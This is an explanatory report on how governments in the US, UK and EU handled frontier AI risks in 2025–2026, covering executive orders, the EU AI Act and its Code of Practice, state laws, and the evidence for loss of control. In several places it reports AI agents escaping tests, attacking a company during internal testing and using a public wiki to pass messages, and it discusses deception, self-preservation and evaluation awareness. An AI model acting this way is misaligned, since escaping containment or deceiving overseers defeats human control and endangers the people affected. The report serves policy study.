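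The survival argument fits the United States best. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, yet the institute was still testing models a year later. The argument is harder to apply to Britain, where no party was threatening to close the institute. There the change mainly removed bias from the institute's work and added crime. Neither view can be fully tested, since nobody knows what would have happened if the American institute had kept its old name and refused to change.

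### Washington in 2026

For most of 2025 the Trump administration relied on voluntary testing and showed little interest in controlling releases. In 2026 it became much more involved, while its testing centre grew weaker.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs national security officials to develop a classified measure of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

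The order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standards and decide which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because no outside expert could catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

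On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used much stronger powers. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement.

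The same department therefore housed a testing centre with no power to stop a release and used export controls, which could stop one. Export controls reach the fifth step on the five-step scale of coverage because they are legally binding. But they skip the third step, because developers had no published threshold for which test results would lead to a withdrawal.

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its deadline in early August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers models' offensive hacking abilities and that the government invites companies to take part. The administration did not publish the framework. In early November, it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses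 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A test of hacking ability is relevant to loss of control because a model that cannot break into other systems would have difficulty escaping. But the test measures only what a model can do when asked. The July incident was surprising because OpenAI's models attacked a real company, not because they were able to hack.

The administration hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. An earlier report had found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones. Without such reports, outsiders cannot tell what the centre tests or whether companies act on the results.

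In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

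Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried in November, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre may gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could happen, but the public will find it hard to judge while the reports remain secret.

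### London in late 2026

The July incident led British members of Parliament to question the voluntary system. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told a different committee that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration".

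That second committee published its own answer on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see new models before release or hear about incidents. Nor does anything have to happen when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework:

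1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No law gives public bodies access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and use inside companies are insufficient.
5. Developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
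8. Safeguards for irreversible releases are insufficient.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates the fourth gap because it began during a test inside the company. The eighth gap mainly concerns models with open weights, which anyone can download. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

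The committee recommends combining several kinds of law, including targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and criminal penalties for misuse. It also wants an international convention, partly because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer training one in California.

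The institute's own access to models is also fragile because it depends on foreign companies. In July another committee's report had cited recent US restrictions and warned that British scientists could lose important technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). A statutory right to test models would be of limited use if the US government prevented companies from exporting them.

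On 29 November the institute's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page warning (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but they believed that AI capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

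They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Loss of control was the main subject of the institute's advice to the prime minister, twenty-one months after a press release about the institute had left out the risk. This is the best evidence that the British remit still covered loss of control despite the word "security".

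Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

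The second and third principles closely match gaps in the committee's list. Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute, and did not announce a law to close those gaps. A cybersecurity bill already before Parliament would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not place a general duty on AI developers to report a model that escapes control.

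The government also promised £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, without saying how much would go to the institute. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and wants to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Trump administration, which will host that meeting, asked AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" and has not said how it will check that they do it.

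## How the risks were written into law

Britain's institute tests models only if their developers agree. The European Union and three US states went further and passed laws that require developers to deal with severe risks. The EU did so by adding a chapter to a law that did not originally cover general-purpose models.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt them. The Council took up general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT's release. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired its meetings, suggested a clause that would have left most general-purpose systems outside the AI Act. France took over the chair in January 2022 and proposed instead that a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use, such as screening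 job applicants, should meet some of the requirements for software built for that use. The governments agreed on a version of this on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but left the Commission to decide the details later.

The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* links the rules on general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI. That link holds for the rules' final form, but the Council's work shows that officials had noticed the lack of such rules earlier.

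Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It wanted to impose duties on the developers of all foundation models, regardless of their capability or use. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to give their models an appropriate level of "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct them.

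By October negotiators were discussing a tiered system with stricter rules for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration in November, and later that month they objected to binding rules for the models themselves. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, without penalties at first.

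Industrial policy was a major reason for this. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies trying to catch up with American developers. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. Critics of the three governments argued that their position would make a small firm building a product on someone else's model responsible for flaws it could neither inspect nor fix.

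Negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The act includes the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but only as a way of complying with binding rules. Developers of models that anyone can freely download and modify are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the models pose systemic risk. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

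### The mechanism, article by article

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 3 | Defines systemic risk |
| 51 | Determines which models count as having systemic risk |
| 52 | Gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission of such a model |
| 55 | Imposes the extra duties |
| 56 | Provides for codes of practice |
| 91–93 | Let the Commission demand information, evaluate models and order changes |
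| 101 | Lets the Commission impose fines |

Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, the threshold for high-impact capabilities rises as those models improve.

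The EU AI Act mentions weapons and loss of control in recital 110, not in its definition of systemic risk. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, impose no duties of their own, but courts and officials use them to interpret the law. Recital 110 copies the Bletchley Declaration's wording on misuse and "issues of control". It also lists CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models, along with bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

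The line about self-replication appeared in the published text of an EU law only sixteen months after OpenAI reported that ARC had tested GPT-4 for this ability.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the class if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it belongs there, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer may try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission may change the threshold without a new law.

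Article 55 then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

The article requires developers to mitigate the risk from their models, and the act leaves the details to a code of practice. The article sets no level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

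### Counting training operations

Engineers estimate the number of operations in a model's training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

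Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a common estimate of training compute, gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
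|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, medium version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

The last row shows the weakness of the measure. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the training operations. The presumption therefore doesn't cover it, and the Commission would have to add it to the class by other means. A count of training operations also leaves out the computing power a model uses later, when it reasons at length about a question.

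Legislators used the measure anyway because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. It also spares small companies. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and says that a handful of companies develop such models.

Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 falls between the two thresholds. The Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold, but the state laws do not apply to any model below theirs, however dangerous it is.

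### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter over nine months, according to the chairs' statement in *AI Act Documents*. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

The safety chapter sets out a procedure to "assess and mitigate" risks. A company first writes a safety and security framework, much like those the leading developers already had. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, works out scenarios in which they could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company repeats this until every identified risk is acceptable.

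Companies must always assess four risks:

- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation, the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour at scale in ways that harm them or society

Three of these risks appeared more often in company frameworks than harmful manipulation did. By signing the Code, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation, which is much like the persuasion risk it had just dropped from its own framework.

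The four listed risks are a minimum. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points to an appendix that requires companies to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. Stelling and colleagues found that every company framework lacked a process for finding unknown risks, and this duty addresses that weakness. But a company could satisfy it with a short list of dangers it has already considered, unless the AI Office objects.

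The Code's counterpart to a capability threshold is a "systemic risk tier". For each of the four risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For offensive hacking, a company might define one tier for finding known flaws in poorly protected systems and another for breaking into well-defended ones without human help. Companies must also leave a safety margin for errors in testing and must estimate when their models will reach the next tier. If the risk is unacceptable or soon will be, they must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model.

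The company defines the tiers and the standard of acceptability. EU law therefore requires the third step on the five-step scale of coverage but does not say where the threshold should be. The main difference from a voluntary framework is that the company must send its framework and a report on each model to a regulator that can challenge its reasoning. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also calls for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

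The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

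By early August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

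Article 55, as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires a company that refuses to sign the code of practice to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". By refusing, Meta gave up a ready-made way to show that it complies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering changes, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that then become binding, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

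The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

The summer's incidents soon dominated the agenda. In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when it had received the report, although the law requires companies to report without undue delay. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict,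 withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned the possibility of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

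In November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

These questions concern loss of control, and the regulator asking them can fine companies that answer badly. No government had been in that position before 2023. But the Commission may not have the power to act on the answers. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models broke out during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a possible case against the companies, in which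 officials could argue that a developer's duty to assess risks includes the risks of its internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that provision was written for planned trials rather than escapes.

If the lawyers are right, the act has a serious gap, because it does not cover escapes before release.

By 6 December the Commission had not fined anyone, ordered a company to change or withdraw a model, or opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. Four months is a short time for a regulator; the Irish fine against Meta came five years after the EU's data protection rules took effect. The Commission was still settling its procedures in October, when it published draft rules. Under these, six kinds of investigative step would each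 restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

Critics want the EU to act faster. In an open letter in November, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. One such claim is whether a model has crossed the computing power threshold, which the developer itself calculates.

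### What the EU's amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The law kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule but delayed many others. Requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

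By late 2026 the European Commission could fine a developer for neglecting loss of control, while the EU AI Act's requirements for software that screens job applicants were still a year away. This reversed the priorities of the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had centred on high-risk uses. Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, do give applicants some protection.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If one company makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, the office therefore supervises both.

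### Four state bills

In the United States, state legislatures acted first. The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 in 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
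|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Virtually the same as SB 53 | Virtually the same as SB 53 |
| Loss of control | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main duties | Safety plan, means of full shutdown, yearly audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Public framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Public framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Public framework, incident reports, yearly independent audits |
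| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Vetoed | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Its "critical harms" included serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, though the bill did not name loss of control. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely. The first fine could have reached $10 million for a model whose computing power cost $100 million.

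The bill's most important provision prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Many opponents feared that it would discourage companies from releasing models openly, because a developer cannot control what others do with a copy.

Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. The 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model supports that argument. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

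After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 largely follows those recommendations. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and applied the strictest duties to companies with revenue above $100 million. Legislators dropped the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*.

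According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers help with CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control. It also covers acts that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight and that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. These rules explicitly cover the period before a model's release, while it is disputed whether EU law does.

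Under SB 53, as in Europe, each company chooses its own thresholds. It may weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act would not have prevented xAI from dropping its thresholds after Grok 4 exceeded them, but it would have required an explanation if those thresholds had been in a framework published under the act. The act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claims to follow a framework it ignores takes a legal risk.

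SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it under SB 53 only if the agents' conduct met the conditions for deception. The state will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, and the reports are exempt from public records law.

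The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The final act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 and creates an office to oversee developers.

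Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's. Unlike those earlier laws, SB 315 requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. California had removed an audit requirement from SB 53. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, but the audit does not make a company's thresholds any stricter.

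The fines are small for these companies. A large developer by definition has yearly revenue of more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of that, compared with up to 3% in the EU. Bad publicity, lawsuits and trouble with regulators may well worry such a company more than the fines would. Only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case under SB 315, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes, so people harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act itself.

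### Attempts to override the states

Several politicians in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters of overriding state AI laws failed to add a provision doing so to the annual defence bill.

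In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not deter the governors. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

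One compromise would be a single national law modelled on SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues against this, saying that California has no reliable way to find out whether companies comply and would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Other states can go further than a weak state law, as Illinois did with audits, but a weak federal law that overrides state laws would stop them from doing so.

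Lawyers disagree about how much of a burden the state laws create. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have essentially created a national framework. The second description fits better for loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The three states define these risks in nearly the same way, and a developer can use much the same safety framework in all of them, though it must meet different reporting deadlines and pay for an audit in Illinois.

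SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Congress could therefore create a national reporting system without overriding California's law.

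## How deep the coverage goes

Congress has not created such a reporting system. But federal bills, orders and agency documents mention AI risks often enough for researchers to count how many name a given risk and how many also set out measures against it.

### How researchers mapped 1,000 documents

CSET's AGORA archive collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. By April 2026, researchers from MIT and CSET had classified more than 1,000 of them, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). They gave each document one of three scores for each of the 24 risk subdomains in the AI Risk Repository.

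| Score | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| 1, no coverage | No mention of the risk |
| 2, minimal coverage | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures |
| 3, good coverage | Explicit measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

A document has to discuss the risk itself to score more than 1. A bill that sets up an oversight board, for example, does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

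Scoring 1,000 documents on 24 risks takes 24,000 judgements, so the researchers used a language model. According to CSET, they chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That trial was very small, given that the model then classified 1,000 documents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project with CSET, reports that the model tends to rate a risk as covered when a text merely uses the language of governance, so its scores are more likely to be too high than too low. The initiative was still working on a systematic validation study in 2026 and relied on spot checks in the meantime.

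Most of the archive's documents are American, and most of those are federal proposals. The map is therefore a poor guide to Europe, where the strongest rules on loss of control apply, but a reasonable guide to what officials and legislators in Washington have written.

### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, narrowed the map to 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They wanted to know whether federal attention matched the views of 272 experts on which sectors are most vulnerable to AI, and found the largest mismatches in finance and health care. Their counts also show how thoroughly the documents treat each risk, using two measures:

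breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ all documents

depth = documents with good coverage ÷ documents that mention the risk

The category closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Of the 684 documents, 38 mention it (a breadth of 5.6%), and 10 of those 38 have good coverage (a depth of 26.3%). The table compares this category with the two closest to catastrophic misuse and with three others.

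| Risk | Mentions | Good coverage | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 16.4% | 42.9% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 5.6% | 44.7% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26.9% | 26.1% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 48.5% | 22.0% |

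About three times as many documents mention cyberattacks and weapons as mention AI pursuing its own goals, and nearly five times as many set out measures to address them. Coverage of loss of control is therefore still thin in this collection, and only one document in 68 treats it in any detail. Toxic content gets as many mentions as AI pursuing its own goals, but 17 documents describe what to do about it.

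Coverage is usually shallow, since no risk has a depth above 50%. Cyberattacks and weapons rank third in depth among the 23 risks the documents mention, while AI pursuing its own goals ranks fourteenth. One likely reason is that misuse is already part of security agencies' work. National security appears in 415 of the documents, more than any other sector.

With only ten documents, a few errors can noticeably change the result. If Claude rated three of them too generously, the depth of coverage for AI pursuing its own goals falls from 26% to 18%.

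The categories don't match the two risks exactly either. A bill about models that copy themselves could fall only under "dangerous capabilities", so 38 may be too low for loss of control. Adding the rows together could count the same document more than once. The weapons category is too broad, as it was in the count of research classifications.

An appendix to the study prints the description of weapons and cyberattacks under the heading for fraud, and vice versa, which looks like a misprint. If the counts were swapped too, cyberattacks and weapons would have 160 mentions and a depth of 38.8%, still far ahead of loss of control.

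### What a count of documents leaves out

The study counts proposed and enacted texts together, so a bill that died in committee weighs as much as a law in force. The published counts do not show how many of the ten documents with good coverage of AI pursuing its own goals took effect. Hung and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of "documentary attention".

The study also gives every document the same weight, and AGORA treats some sections of longer acts as separate documents. One section of a law on flood forecasting concerns research fellowships in hydrology and mentions AI as a possible research topic, and it counts as much as a presidential order on frontier models.

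The coverage leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, so it understates what the government does about misuse, which older laws on weapons and hacking already cover. It does not understate what the government does about loss of control.

The period and jurisdiction also exclude a good deal. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws all name loss of control, but they are state laws. President Trump's June 2026 order on testing for hacking ability came after the period ended. Some national security documents are classified and would not be in the archive.

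A short mention of a risk is not necessarily a failure. Hung and colleagues suggest that some drafters may have kept their texts brief to leave regulators flexibility, while others may have engaged in "symbolic governance", acknowledging a risk without setting enforceable terms. Counting mentions cannot distinguish between the two. SaferAI's low scores for company safety frameworks suggest that vagueness is not limited to legislators.

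### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

Thin coverage would be easier to defend if the evidence were also limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to an AI system escaping control. It assessed whether each study's test measured the intended property, covered the property's full scope, and produced a result that would hold outside the laboratory. Three of its authors rated every study separately and settled differences by majority vote.

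| Property | Meaning | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training but differs from the intended one | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown or modification | Weakly plausible |
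| Agency | Pursuing complex goals independently | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself and continuing to run without help | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Understanding what it is and what circumstances it is in | Weakly implausible |

These labels describe the evidence and are not probabilities. "Weakly plausible" means the evidence points towards the property but has serious weaknesses. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments, but researchers still can't tell whether models in those experiments were pursuing a goal or imitating patterns that the artificial prompts had set up.

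Coverage of autonomous replication rests on two studies with conflicting findings, and the evidence is among the least settled of the eight. This is awkward for governments because self-replication is the form of loss of control they wrote down first, in the White House commitments, Biden's executive order and the recitals of the AI Act.

The review's conclusion about situational awareness may already be out of date. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI was warning that its models' awareness of being evaluated limited what it could conclude from its alignment tests.

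There are two reasons to take the review's caution seriously. Three of its six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they had no obvious motive to play the risk down. The review also selected studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, and still found the evidence weak.

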